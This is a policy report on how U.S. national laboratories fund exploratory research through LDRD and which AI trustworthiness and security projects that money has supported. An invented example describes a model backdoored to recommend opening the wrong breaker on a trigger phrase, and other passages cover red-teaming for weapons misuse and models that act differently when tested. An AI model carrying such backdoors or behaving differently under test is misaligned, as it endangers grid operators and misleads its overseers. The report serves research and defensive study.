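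The ban on topping up existing work protects Congress's control over spending. Without it, a laboratory that had overspent on a weapons program could cover the shortfall with money collected from all its other customers. The ban also prevents laboratories from using LDRD to add money to AI safety work that already has a sponsor. If the Department of Homeland Security pays a team to test ten models and the money runs out after seven, LDRD cannot pay for the last three. The team could still propose a project on a different question, such as why the tests gave inconsistent results. The laboratory makes the first judgment about where one "specific task" ends and another begins.

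The ban on projects that need other money has a larger effect on LDRD as seed money. An LDRD project must have technical goals it can reach on its own budget, even if the results are only useful to someone who pays for the next stage. LDRD therefore cannot cover the first third of a project while the team looks for someone to pay for the rest, as ordinary seed money might. A team has to narrow its idea to a question it can answer completely with the money available.

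There is an exception for legislation and for cooperative research and development agreements, under which a laboratory and an outside partner do research together. This exception could be useful for AI safety because the most capable models belong to companies. Under such an agreement, a laboratory could, for example, combine LDRD funds with staff time from a developer, even if the project needed both to succeed.

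### What changed in August 2026

In its March 2026 report to Congress, the Department of Energy wrote that it "reviews and concurs with each proposed LDRD project" before work begins, to check that the project complies with department policy. This described practice under the previous order, 413.2C. Five months later, Order 413.2D stated that site office concurrence for individual projects "is not required".

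The Department of Energy approved 413.2C in October 2015 and made a minor change to it in August 2018. The previous version, issued in April 2006, shows in more detail how much closer federal supervision used to be.

| | 2006 order (413.2B) | 2026 order (413.2D) |
|---|---|---|
| Individual projects | Site office reviews and concurs each year, before work starts or continues | No concurrence required |
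| Program plan | Every year, with a requested funding level | At least every five years, or after a significant change in selection |
| Active projects | Yearly data sheet for each project, and an annual report with a summary of each | Data for the report to Congress and other data that the laboratory and department agree on |
| Finished projects | Report to the department's technical information office | Same, but one combined report may replace individual ones |

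The end of project-by-project concurrence is the only one of these differences that clearly dates from August 2026. The five-year plan is probably new as well, since the March report still referred to annual planning. The lighter reporting could date from the 2015 revision.

The change removes a limited check. Sandia had 536 projects in fiscal year 2025, so an official who spent an hour on each would have needed more than 13 working weeks a year. An hour is enough to notice that a project duplicates a sponsor's work or has no plausible link to a mission, but not to form an independent view of the science. Still, the reviewer worked for the government, not the contractor, and no one outside the laboratory now has to make that check before money is spent. The order instead holds laboratories accountable for performing according to their plans, so a federal official is more likely to find a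 bad decision after the project has been funded.

The order does not stop a site office from reviewing a project anyway. It also lets NNSA set its own policies, so the weapons laboratories could face stricter review than the others.

The department revised the order as part of a wider effort to cut paperwork. According to Berkeley Lab's *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026), the first phase revised or canceled about 58 directives, 34 of which applied to the lab. In DOE's *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), Energy Secretary Chris Wright said the changes removed unnecessary barriers so that scientists could spend more time on research. The announcement also cited three decades of outside reviews that found the department's rules too complex.

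Laboratory directors had argued for something similar. *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity*, by Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that monitors Livermore, reported how the directors of Livermore and Los Alamos made the case for the effort, then called Project Velocity. The directors said that the department tends to add rules after particular incidents, and that these rules are hard to remove even when people consider them a burden. This could plausibly explain how an hour of federal review per project might survive without anyone showing that it was useful. By contrast, the American Institute of Physics reported in 2025 that the leading Democrats on the department's spending bills had asked GAO to study an earlier order easing reviews of laboratory construction, because they feared cost overruns and delays. Their request did not concern LDRD, where far less money is at risk in any one project.

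The new rules bind contractors through their contracts, so they took effect at different times at different laboratories. Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*, which lists the department's orders that bind its contractor, gives 18 August 2026 as the effective date of Order 413.2D. Berkeley was then still planning to update its own policies to match over the following weeks and months. Fiscal year 2027 began in October 2026, so its projects are the first large group that laboratories could start without federal concurrence. The AI projects in the fiscal year 2025 reports went through the older process.

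### How three laboratories divide the money

#### Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge National Laboratory has six subprograms. The costs and project counts below come from ORNL (2026), the laboratory's report on the projects it completed in fiscal year 2025. The last column is the cost divided by the number of active projects.

| Subprogram | Cost ($ million) | Active projects | Mean cost ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
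| Director's R&D | 47.1 | 105 | 449,000 |
| Seed | 7.0 | 52 | 135,000 |
| University of Tennessee–Oak Ridge Innovation Institute fellowships | 3.7 | 16 | 232,000 |
| Distinguished Staff Fellowships | 3.6 | 16 | 224,000 |
| Early Career Competition | 2.3 | 22 | 106,000 |
| Strategic Hire | 1.7 | 6 | 284,000 |
| Total | 65.5 | 217 | 302,000 |

These are costs for one year, not for whole projects. They understate the cost of a full year of work, because a project that ended in December or started in June still counts as one active project.

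The Director's program receives 72 percent of the money and mostly funds research within initiatives that the laboratory's leaders have chosen. The laboratory had twelve initiatives in fiscal year 2025, on subjects from enzyme engineering to fusion reactor walls. The stated focus of the AI initiative was "secure, trustworthy, and energy-efficient AI". A proposal on AI safety would therefore fit the wording of a laboratory priority, but it would compete with proposals to use AI for faster discoveries or to automate experiments, which the same initiative covers.

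Initiatives are temporary, and Oak Ridge finished at least four of the twelve in fiscal year 2025, including one on nuclear nonproliferation. A researcher who applies when no suitable initiative is open has to seek other funding, most likely from the Seed program, which takes risky ideas to the proof-of-principle stage and is open to work outside the initiatives. Seed projects average $135,000 a year, which probably pays for less than one full-time researcher.

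The Early Career Competition usually selects one person from each of the eight research directorates each year. Together with the Seed program, it accounted for about a third of the projects but only 14 percent of the money. If these are the projects that researchers propose independently, Oak Ridge meets the "significant number" provision easily by count but much less convincingly by spending. This comparison slightly understates the role of researchers in the Director's program, since individuals and small teams also write the proposals that compete within an initiative.

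#### Argonne

Argonne National Laboratory also gives most weight to its leaders' priorities. The largest part of its program, Prime, supports major initiatives in the laboratory's strategic plan, according to its *2025 LDRD Annual Report* (2026). Another part, Innovate, is for staff proposals outside those areas. It includes a Seed competition in which postdoctoral and early-career researchers can propose small projects of their own. Two further tracks support named fellowships and joint work with partner institutions.

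Argonne's Swift track has no direct counterpart at Oak Ridge. Swift projects last a year at most, and researchers can use them to prepare for a particular funding opportunity or to explore an idea before writing a full proposal. Of the three laboratories' tracks, Swift is the closest to ordinary seed money. For example, if a federal agency is expected to request proposals in nine months for testing AI agents, a Swift project could produce the first results that make Argonne's bid credible, provided that the project's own small goal does not depend on winning.

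Short projects seem to be common at Argonne. More than 70 of the projects in its report on work completed in fiscal year 2025 also began that year. This helps explain why Argonne spent only about $179,000 per project, compared with $302,000 at Oak Ridge, although each laboratory has roughly 200 projects.

#### Berkeley

Berkeley Lab funds projects through three tracks. Multi-Area Topics are for collaborations between parts of the laboratory. One of the three topics for fiscal year 2025 was using machine learning to speed up science. Early Career Development gives new researchers two or three years to develop ideas they can take to the Department of Energy's regular programs. Area Priorities are subjects that matter to a particular division, whose managers help select the projects.

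The laboratory received 157 submissions for fiscal year 2025 and reported 109 funded projects worth $27.5 million. The ratio of these numbers, 69 percent, is not a success rate because the funded projects include continuing ones. Berkeley mentions seven new early-career researchers "in addition to the continuations" from 2023 and 2024. The laboratory does not say whether teams with continuing projects had to submit again and so appear among the 157.

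If a third of the funded projects, about 36, were new, the success rate for new proposals would be 23 percent if all 157 submissions were for new projects. It would be 43 percent, or 36 of 84 new proposals, if the other 73 projects also had to submit renewals and all of them succeeded. Both rates depend on the assumed number of new projects, so Berkeley's figures do not establish how hard it is to get a first award.

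Berkeley also expected to add several projects during the year, and the Department of Energy's final count was 121. A laboratory can therefore respond to something new between annual calls. Oak Ridge can similarly fund projects that its deputy director selects to meet emerging needs.

### An invented proposal from call to final report

Suppose an electric utility wants to use an open-weight language model, whose parameters anyone can download, to read alarms from its substations and recommend switching actions to the operators. A power engineer and a machine-learning researcher at a laboratory with the same funding tracks as Oak Ridge worry that the model could contain a backdoor. Someone who handled it earlier might have trained it to behave normally until a certain phrase appears in an alarm, and then to recommend opening the wrong circuit breaker. Ordinary tests would probably miss the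 backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase.

The two researchers apply to the Seed program for $140,000 over one year. They plan to make 60 copies of the model, plant a different backdoor in each of 30, and give the other 30 an equal amount of harmless training. Without the harmless training, a test might detect only that someone had retrained the model. They aim to flag at least 80 percent of the backdoored copies and no more than 10 percent of the clean ones. The project is easy to link to the department's missions because the department is responsible for the security of the energy system.

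The researchers' first draft breaks two rules. It ends with a trial in the utility's control room that the utility would pay for, so the project could not reach its goals on LDRD money alone. They replace the trial with one on a simulated grid. The draft also budgets for a new server, although the laboratory already has suitable machines with time to spare, so they remove it. They also confirm that no sponsor is already paying them to test this model.

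A reviewer from the computing division points out that people who plant their own backdoors know what to look for. The team agrees to let a colleague outside the project prepare 20 of the 60 copies, 10 altered and 10 clean, using methods kept secret until the end. Another reviewer asks how operators would cope with false alarms, so the team plans to count them. Both suggestions add little to the project's cost, and the first turns out to determine how much the result is worth.

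The director approves the project. Before August 2026, the site office also had to concur before the researchers could start. Now they can start once the laboratory has opened an account for them.

The test flags 24 of the 30 altered copies, exactly 80 percent, and 3 of the 30 clean ones, so the project has met its goal. But it finds 19 of the 20 backdoors that the team planted and only 5 of the 10 that the colleague planted. The 50 percent rate is more relevant to an attacker whose methods are unknown. With only ten copies, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent, so the project has not shown that a utility could rely on the test.

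Subject to any classification, the laboratory must send a final report to the department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, which keeps a database of them. At Oak Ridge, the published summary of a finished project contains a description, a short statement of its relevance to the missions, and the results. In a summary of this length, the team could report the 80 percent and leave out the 50 percent without writing anything false. The order requires laboratories to evaluate the quality of the research, but an outside reader usually has only the summary to judge it by.

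A trial in the control room would be a separate project, and most of its funding would probably have to come from outside LDRD.

### Which AI safety questions fit the missions

Reviewers can see at once why the department should care about the grid proposal, which gives it an advantage unrelated to its technical quality. The same is true of work on errors in models that control laboratory instruments and of tests for whether a chatbot would help someone build a nuclear device. In each case, a failure of the AI system would be a failure in something the department is already responsible for.

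Other questions fit the department's mission only if researchers tie them to a specific use. No part of the department exists to answer the general question of whether a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested. A team could still study that question in an AI agent that runs chemistry experiments, where a misleading test result could lead to damaged equipment or months of wasted work. The project would be relevant to the mission, but its findings might not apply to a model that writes software or advises patients. The team would need separate tests to find out, and a mission review gives it little reason to run them.

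Some subjects, such as discrimination by hiring software and the effect of generated videos on elections, are outside the department's work and would be hard to fund through LDRD under almost any description. Other agencies may be better placed to study them, so leaving them out is not necessarily a fault of LDRD. But LDRD cannot replace a national program on AI safety, because its reviewers ask whether a project is relevant to the department's missions and never have to compare it with a more important project outside those missions.

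Project size and length are also obstacles. Training large models from scratch to see when a harmful tendency first appears would require far more money than an average Oak Ridge Director's project receives in a year. Following deployed systems for five or ten years would exceed the normal time limit. The program is better suited to a new test, a demonstration of an attack or an early theory. These resemble the projects that Jefferson Lab normally expects, which its *Laboratory Directed Research & Development* page lists as studies of new approaches, "proof of principle" experiments, and early designs for facilities or devices.

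### Should laboratories make the choice themselves?

The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that laboratories should choose their own projects because no single program officer can foresee where breakthroughs will come from. It says a laboratory knows its own staff better than Department of Energy headquarters does and can move money to an early idea faster. IFP adds that laboratories have an incentive to choose well, since good choices often win them later funding from the department.

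The essay's main example is a 2008 LDRD grant from Berkeley to a team studying CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists later turned into a tool for editing genes. Jennifer Doudna, one of the team's lead researchers, published a key paper in 2012 and shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The second example is self-driving laboratories, which use robots and AI to run experiments. Oak Ridge, Argonne and Berkeley all funded these with LDRD money before several new federal programs appeared.

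Both cases show that laboratories can spot good ideas early, but not how often they do, because IFP picked the cases after they had succeeded, from a program that now funds more than 2,000 projects a year. A fair test would also count the projects that led nowhere and the good ideas that federal program officers funded first. For AI safety, speed is a stronger argument for local choice, because it does not depend on laboratories being unusually good at choosing successful projects. A new type of attack can become a practical problem within months, and a one-year Swift project or an award between annual calls can start long before Congress could fund a program.

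The incentive that IFP praises is less helpful for AI safety. If a laboratory's reward for choosing a good project is later money from the department, it will prefer projects that the department is likely to fund. That works for self-driving laboratories, which the department wants for its own research. But it gives a director little reason to support even a good proposal on an AI safety question that no federal office has a budget for, and seed money would make the most difference for those questions.

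Existing strengths have a similar effect. Argonne chooses Prime projects partly for how well they fit its existing facilities, capabilities and expertise. This is sensible for a laboratory with a large X-ray source. But a laboratory without AI safety specialists will receive few proposals on the subject, fund few of them, and so have little reason to hire such specialists. Seventeen laboratories could all neglect AI safety by making reasonable choices of this kind, and no one is responsible for noticing.

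IFP suggests that Congress raise the 6 percent limit and encourage more laboratories to spend up to it. More money would help proposals that narrowly missed an award, but laboratories would distribute it through the same reviews and to much the same subjects. A director who wanted more AI safety research could name it in the annual call, which would cost less. Jefferson Lab already does this with other subjects, announcing a topic of special interest in some years.

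## What AI trustworthiness and security research has the money paid for?

LDRD has paid for core AI safety projects at Livermore, Los Alamos, Argonne and Oak Ridge, but the laboratories have published few results from the latest ones. In fiscal year 2025, Argonne developed a way to test whether AI models could help someone attack infrastructure or build a weapon, but reported no test results. Oak Ridge studied vulnerabilities in AI models and withheld its findings. Los Alamos described only its plans for a project on the risks of AI. Livermore has published more, although its recent safety papers came mostly from projects with another main purpose.

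The table lists the main examples, not every relevant project.

| Laboratory | Project | Subject | Category | Public outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore | 20-ERD-014 | Guarantees that models behave safely | Core | Papers |
| Livermore | 23-ERD-030 | Training AI together with simulations | Adjacent | Papers, some of them on AI safety |
| Livermore | 23-ERD-029 | Concepts inside scientific AI models | Adjacent | Papers and software |
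| Los Alamos | 20250639DI | Testing AI and its risks | Core | Plans |
| Argonne | 2025-0489 | Misuse of AI for attacks and weapons | Core | Description of a test framework |
| Argonne | 2025-0447 | Steering a model that reads X-ray images | Adjacent | Demonstration |
| Argonne | 2025-0411 | Showing the sources behind answers | Adjacent | Prototype |
| Argonne | 2025-0492 | Testing models on weather plots | Adjacent | Accuracy figures |
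| Oak Ridge | 11740 | Vulnerabilities in AI models | Core | Withheld |
| Oak Ridge | 11481 | Weather, flood and reservoir forecasts | Adjacent | Accuracy figures |
| Oak Ridge | 11049 | Automated network defense | AI for security | Simulator and trained agents |

### Livermore

#### Guarantees for high-stakes uses

Livermore's project 20-ERD-014 started from the problem that a machine-learning model can do well in development and then fail in use because conditions have changed. In *Safe and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Kailkhura attributed such changes to deliberate manipulation or natural corruption of the input. For example, a camera might misread a pressure gauge because someone has put a sticker on the dial or because the lens is dirty. Kailkhura described many of the laboratory's applications as "high regret" and wrote that researchers lacked the mathematics to guarantee correct behavior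 in them.

Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone alters its input to fool it. The alteration can be too small for a person to notice. If a classifier labels 950 of 1,000 test images correctly, but only 600 after the strongest attack the testers can find, its ordinary accuracy is 95 percent and its robust accuracy is 60 percent. The true robust accuracy may be lower, since a better attack might fool the model on more images.

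A certificate removes this doubt because it is a mathematical proof that no alteration below a certain size can change the model's answer for a given input. The proof covers only the type of alteration it assumes, so a certificate against slight changes in brightness would not protect against the sticker.

Kailkhura planned to develop models with guaranteed robustness, and statistical methods for examining and debugging models after training. The early papers included a 2020 survey of ways to detect anomalous inputs. Detection is a more modest defense than guaranteed robustness, because the system only has to flag the input and alert someone. That may be enough for a gauge that an engineer can check in person, but it is much less adequate for a system that has to act within a second.

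In *Robust and Efficient Machine Learning for Mission-Critical Applications*, a set of slides labeled "SafeML LDRD", Kailkhura named power grids, healthcare and the security of computer-controlled equipment as areas where a wrong or slow decision could endanger people or waste expensive experiments. Kailkhura also noted that attackers can manipulate text and graphs as well as images, so spam filters and malware detectors are vulnerable too.

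#### Safety papers from a simulation project

*FY25 LDRD Project Accomplishments* (Wheeler, 2026) describes Livermore's next relevant project, 23-ERD-030, as an attempt to combine neural networks with scientific simulations, which are often too slow and expensive to run as much as scientists would like.

Neural networks normally learn from gradients, which show how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. Many simulation codes cannot supply gradients, so the Livermore team's method, DeepZero, runs the combined system with slightly different parameter values and compares the results. If raising a parameter from 2.00 to 2.01 lowers the error from 10.0 to 9.9, the slope is about −10, so the parameter should go up. The method works with almost any simulation but needs very many runs. According to Wheeler, the amount of computing required was still a hindrance when the project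 ended.

That cost led the team to AI safety research. To reduce the expensive part of the training, the researchers considered first training the network on adversarial data, so they studied adversarial robustness. They also considered adapting existing language models for scientific work, which led them to study how well these models reason and how often they hallucinate, or present false information as fact.

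In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used scaling laws to study robustness. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a series of training runs, that predicts how performance changes with more data, larger models or more computing power. Researchers can use it to judge whether a method is worth pursuing before paying for the largest run.

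With invented numbers, suppose that robust accuracy is 60 percent at some level of computing power, 66 percent with ten times as much, and 69 percent with a hundred times as much. Each tenfold increase adds half as much as the one before. If this continued forever, the total gain would be

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 percentage points

and accuracy would never exceed 72 percent. A laboratory that needed 95 percent would have to find another method, whatever its budget. The weak point is the assumption that the pattern continues, because a new training method could change the curve.

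The comparison with people matters because an attack is supposed to change a picture without changing what it shows. If people also misread the altered picture, the attack may have changed what it shows, and it would be unfair to count the model's answer as a failure.

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that more computing power is not enough for robustness. Its acknowledgements credit both 23-ERD-030 and another Livermore project, 22-DR-009, which developed low-power image-recognition chips that work without a central clock. The chips used four to five times less energy than an equivalent conventional design, and a built-in selector chose the right model for the current conditions 93 percent of the time. Someone looking for AI safety projects would be unlikely to pick out 22-DR-009 from its title, "Designing Asynchronous Circuits for Dynamic Machine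 Learning Adaptation".

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026), which cites the 2024 Livermore study, treats the robustness problem as still unsolved.

Wheeler also lists a 2024 paper on unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training material from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A developer might want to remove a language model's knowledge of how to make a pathogen more dangerous but keep the rest of what it knows about biology. It is hard to confirm that the information is gone, because a model may stop answering the obvious question but still answer a rephrased one.

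By the definitions used here, 23-ERD-030 is an adjacent project that produced some core research. Its main aim was faster simulation, but the team also studied unlearning, which it would have had no reason to do if it had been interested only in simulation.

#### Looking inside scientific models

Project 23-ERD-029 dealt with interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its output. Scientists find it hard to rely on a neural network that predicts fluid flow if they can't tell whether it has learned anything about fluids. The Livermore team looked for recognizable concepts in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

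One of the team's tools was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites these activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at any time. With it, the researchers found features in fluid-dynamics models that corresponded to phases of a vortex, and Wheeler reports that they could also control these features. Control is better evidence that the model uses a feature, because a feature that is active whenever a vortex appears might only be correlated with it. If increasing the feature makes the model predict a stronger vortex, the model is probably using it.

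The team published work on sparse autoencoders at a 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability, a field that mainly studies how neural networks such as language models work internally. The methods clearly carry over from fluid models to other models, but the specific findings probably do not, since finding a feature for vortices is little help in judging whether a chatbot is honest.

The same project built AI agents that turn a scientist's plain-language request into actions in visualization software, and a later paper from the team covered how to evaluate such agents. The project as a whole is adjacent to AI safety, because it aimed to help scientists understand and use their models.

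Explainable AI plays an even smaller part in 23-ERD-014, which improved the polishing of tiny fuel capsules for fusion experiments. The researchers used it to detect abnormal motion during polishing. But Livermore would judge the project by its capsules, and the main success was a grinding step about three times faster than before, which the laboratory already uses in production.

#### Trust in language models

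Livermore researchers also took part in TrustLLM, a study led by Lehigh University. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the collaborators reviewed more than 600 papers and tested 16 language models on 30 public datasets, covering eight dimensions of trustworthiness. These included fairness, privacy and machine ethics, such as whether a model recognizes that a request implies harm to another person. Separate scores are more useful than a single one because a model that refuses every doubtful request might do well on ethics but be unhelpful to legitimate users. It is unclear whether LDRD paid for Livermore's share of the work, so TrustLLM is better evidence of the laboratory's expertise than of what the program has funded.

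Kailkhura worked on TrustLLM, led 20-ERD-014, and co-authored papers from both 23-ERD-029 and 23-ERD-030. This suggests that a small group does much of Livermore's public work on the subject. It also gives some support to the idea that early funding builds expertise that later projects can use, although the same people might have pursued these questions anyway.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's leaders give more prominence to using AI than to making it trustworthy and secure. In the laboratory's *LDRD Program Overview FY25* (2026), the director, Kimberly Budil, highlighted AI agents that run fusion studies on two of the world's most powerful supercomputers. Livermore sorts its LDRD projects into 11 research areas, none of which is specific to AI or AI safety. The closest is high-performance computing, simulation and data science.

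### Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory has a core project called "Artificial Intelligence for Mission: Test, Evaluation, and Risk", led by Earl Lawrence. According to the laboratory's *FY25 Annual Progress Report*, the team plans to evaluate AI across the laboratory's missions and assess the risks in materials science, biosecurity, energy and simulations that combine several kinds of physics. It also intends to build a process that takes an AI system through testing and risk assessment to deployment.

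This kind of assessment has to consider the consequences of errors as well as their number. An AI system that misfiles 1 percent of a laboratory's documents is a nuisance, while one that misses 1 percent of the dangerous sequences in synthetic DNA orders could contribute to a disaster. General-purpose benchmarks rarely make this distinction, but a laboratory with its own weapons scientists and biologists is well placed to make it.

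The project is a Director's Initiative, a type of LDRD project for which senior leaders identify the topic and the lead scientist. The program office then invites a proposal, and reviewers check whether the research is sound and fits the program's objectives. An AI safety project with a senior sponsor can get funding this way without competing against other proposals.

The seed money can also be large. Los Alamos spent $49 million on 19 Director's Initiatives in fiscal year 2025, or about $2.6 million each. By comparison, it spent roughly $300,000 on each of its 193 Exploratory Research projects, the main route for ideas from individual staff. The laboratory did not state the budget of Lawrence's project.

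Los Alamos National Laboratory has reported only what the project will do, so there is no evidence yet of what the team has found. The process is also meant to speed up the adoption of AI, and testers who are expected to deliver usable systems may be reluctant to reject one. The laboratory could reduce this pressure by setting the pass mark for each use before testing begins and by publishing how many systems failed.

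### Argonne

#### SAFER-AI

Argonne's SAFER-AI, project 2025-0489, dealt with the misuse of AI. Duane Verner and two colleagues wanted to assess whether AI models could contribute to attacks on critical infrastructure or make it easier to acquire chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. Their approach was red teaming, in which testers act as attackers or malicious users and try to make a system fail or cause harm.

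Testing a model directly for weapons knowledge is awkward because judging whether its instructions would work requires the same dangerous knowledge, and the questions and correct answers become sensitive documents. The Argonne team avoided this by using non-sensitive technologies as stand-ins. As a hypothetical example, testers might ask a model to plan the production of a harmless industrial chemical that requires similar skill in purification and troubleshooting. Any qualified chemist could grade the answer, and the laboratory could share the test with the company that made the model.

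The value of such a test depends on how well a model's performance on the stand-in predicts its performance on the weapon. A model may have been trained on far more text about the industrial chemical than about the weapon, in which case the test would exaggerate the danger. Developers also train models to refuse requests about weapons, and a harmless question would not trigger the refusal. The test can therefore measure what a model can do, but not whether its safeguards would block a request about the weapon.

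A laboratory with secure facilities could check the first of these problems by giving a few models both versions of the test. If five models ranked in the same order on both, that would be encouraging, since the chance of a random match is only 1 in 120. The match still wouldn't show how much danger a particular score represents.

Argonne National Laboratory reported that the team had developed a flexible software framework and a standardized evaluation process, and that the project had "set a new benchmark in AI risk management". It did not name the models tested or say how often they gave dangerous help, so the benchmark claim is hard to assess. The project started and finished within fiscal year 2025, which was probably enough time to build and demonstrate a framework but not to validate it.

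Verner also led project 2025-0480, "AI Infrastructure and Grid Security Platform", a planning tool for deciding where to build AI data centers, taking into account power supply, gas, water and severe weather. Despite its title, the project did not address the safety of AI models.

#### Steering a model's activations

Project 2025-0447 tried to adapt a vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, to X-ray science. These models learn mostly from ordinary photographs and may miss or misjudge the flaws that matter in an X-ray diffraction image. Retraining them is expensive and can make them worse at what they already do well.

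The researchers used activation steering instead, which changes a model's activations while it is running and leaves its parameters alone. They compared the activations for images with and without a particular flaw and used the difference as a steering vector. Suppose that three of the activations average (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) for flawed images and (1.2, 0.5, 1.4) for clean ones. The steering vector is

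(2.0, 0.5, 1.0) − (1.2, 0.5, 1.4) = (0.8, 0, −0.4)

Adding half of this vector to a new image's activations pushes the model moderately toward reporting the flaw. A real vector has thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

If the push is too small, the model keeps its original bias, and if it is too large, the model might report flaws in clean images. The team demonstrated the method on miniGPT-4, an open model, using a published image library, and investigated how to adjust the push to detect flaws more accurately. Argonne did not report accuracy before and after steering, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

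This project is adjacent to AI safety because it was meant to improve X-ray analysis. The technique could be useful for safety work, since researchers can use it to look for a direction associated with false or harmful answers. It requires access to the model's internal workings, so an outside laboratory could apply it to an open-weight model but not to one it can only reach through a company's website.

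#### Showing where an answer came from

Engineers who ask a language model about a power grid need to know whether the answer is based on grid data or made up. Project 2025-0411 worked on this problem using retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up relevant material and gives it to the language model along with the question.

Power-system data are difficult to search this way because some are in documents and others in tables or physical models. The Argonne researchers converted the data into a common form that records how items are related, and developed a search method that follows these connections. A question about an overloaded line could then bring up the line's rating and the manual that explains what to do. The researchers produced a prototype and a document describing its capabilities.

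Argonne reported greater transparency but no error rates. A visible source lets an engineer check an answer, but the answer can still misrepresent the source. For example, a model might cite the right table but read the wrong row. To find out how often this happens, researchers could take 200 answers and count how many cite a relevant source and how many are supported by the source they cite. If 190 cited a relevant source but only 160 were supported by it, the citations would make the system look more reliable than it was.

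#### Tests built by scientists who wanted to use AI

Some of Argonne's most concrete findings came from scientists testing whether a model was good enough for their own work. In project 2025-0492, atmospheric scientists wrote 144 multiple-choice questions about weather plots. OpenAI's models answered an average of 67 percent correctly, compared with 33 percent for the leading open alternatives.

If each average rests on 144 answers, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so the difference is far too large to be chance. But a model that misreads a third of weather plots would be a poor choice for unsupervised quality control, which the team planned to explore next. The scores cover only models from 2025, so the more lasting product is Nepho, the open-source test software that the laboratory can use to repeat the comparison on newer models.

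In project 2025-0464, physicists preparing the Mu2e experiment built a system that uses locally run language models to find information in the experiment's documents. They found that its scores depended strongly on how they generated artificial test questions, and concluded that an accurate evaluation needed real questions. This is also relevant to AI safety because developers often use AI to write their test questions, which may be easier for a model than the questions people ask in practice.

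A third group, in project 2025-0496, gave an AI agent partial control of an X-ray microscope. The agent interpreted requests and images, but ordinary fixed programs carried out the multi-step procedures. In June 2025, the agent found features that users had described, and it refined the scan by itself. Limiting the agent to tested procedures is a simple safeguard because it cannot invent a dangerous procedure, though it can still choose the wrong one. All three projects are adjacent to AI safety work, and their main purpose was to get scientific work done.

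### Oak Ridge

#### The AI Initiative

Oak Ridge's AI Initiative aims to use AI to speed up discoveries, automate experiments, and support national security through threat detection, decision-making and planning. These are all uses for AI, so "trustworthy" in the initiative's stated focus describes a quality the laboratory wants in all its AI projects, not a research area with its own projects. The word applies only loosely to some of the projects that finished in fiscal year 2025.

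#### The withheld vulnerability study

Project 11740, "Artificial Intelligence Models Vulnerability Research at Scale", is the only one of these that is clearly a core AI safety project. ORNL named five researchers but published no description or results, because it had determined that the results were Controlled Unclassified Information, unclassified material that the government may not freely release.

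The title suggests a search for weaknesses across many models, or with a great deal of computing power. There are good reasons to keep such findings private, since a list of weaknesses in widely used models would help attackers as much as defenders, and developers might need time to fix them. But secrecy also prevents other researchers from checking the work or learning from it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the project found any serious problems. ORNL could perhaps have disclosed how many models the team examined, or whether the team had informed their developers, without revealing how any attack works.

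#### An assurance project about floods

Project 11481, "Assurance of Artificial Intelligence for Science Applications", was mainly about forecasting weather, river flow and reservoir levels, although its title also sounds like core AI safety research. The team developed methods for explaining predictions and estimating their uncertainty, but used them to improve forecasts for hydropower and flood control.

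One model predicted how much water would flow into reservoirs up to 30 days ahead, and the explanations showed which weather and river conditions had influenced the forecast. Another classified floods in two mid-Atlantic river basins, with an accuracy of 92 percent for river floods, 93 percent for storm surges and 80 percent for low-frequency surges. ORNL did not say how many events these percentages were based on, so their precision is unknown.

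The team also developed a large general-purpose model for weather and land processes, though this work has little to do with assurance. The model made land-surface simulations up to ten times faster and ran on 65,536 of the Frontier supercomputer's graphics processors with up to 98 percent efficiency.

The part of the project closest to AI safety is uncertainty quantification, estimating how far a prediction is likely to be from the truth. A forecast of "between 80 and 120 cubic meters per second, with 90 percent confidence" is more useful to a reservoir operator than "100", if the 90 percent is accurate. Researchers can check this by counting how often the actual value falls within the stated range.

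Take a model that has issued 90 percent ranges on 200 days. About 180 of the actual values should fall inside them. If only 150 do, the ranges are right just 75 percent of the time, and the model is overconfident. An overall count of 180 can also be misleading:

| Days | Number | Actual value within the range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 180 | 171 | 95% |
| Flood | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |

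The model passes the overall test exactly, but the actual flow falls outside its ranges on more than half of the days when the operator most needs them. The width of the ranges also matters, because a model could pass any such test by predicting a range as wide as zero to a million. ORNL reported that the project's uncertainty estimates were reliable and consistent with the forecast errors, but didn't give figures for how often they held, either overall or during floods.

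The checking method works for any model that outputs confidence estimates, including a language model, so expertise from the project could be useful well outside hydrology. The project is adjacent to AI trustworthiness and security research because its main results were forecasts.

Project 11960, "Credible, Trustworthy, Automated Materials Discovery Beyond Inorganics", has an even weaker connection to trustworthiness. The researchers explored MatterGen, a Microsoft model that proposes crystal structures, and built a system for refining and simulating materials. On trustworthiness, they mostly laid groundwork for comparing simulated vibrations with neutron experiments. Making such comparisons is good scientific practice, but most of the reported findings concern training times and the behavior of beryllium fluoride.

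#### Cyberwheel and other uses of AI for security

In Project 11049, the Oak Ridge team wanted to train AI agents to respond by themselves to automated attacks on networks that control power plants and other infrastructure, because human defenders may be too slow. The team built Cyberwheel, a practice environment for these agents.

The agents used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and receives a reward for good outcomes. This suits network defense because the benefit of a decision may appear only several steps later. The agents learned to place decoys, fake machines that waste an intruder's time and reveal the attack. According to ORNL, they could do this in network layouts that were not in their training, and in at least one case the intruder attacked a decoy instead of the real server.

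A network simulation is fast but simplified, so an agent that does well there might fail on a real network. The team moved its agents to an emulation, which runs virtual machines and resembles a real network more closely. The agents still worked there. Cyberwheel's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of machines. Many existing simulators had performed poorly in the team's tests with more than 100 machines. ORNL did not report how often the agents stopped an attack.

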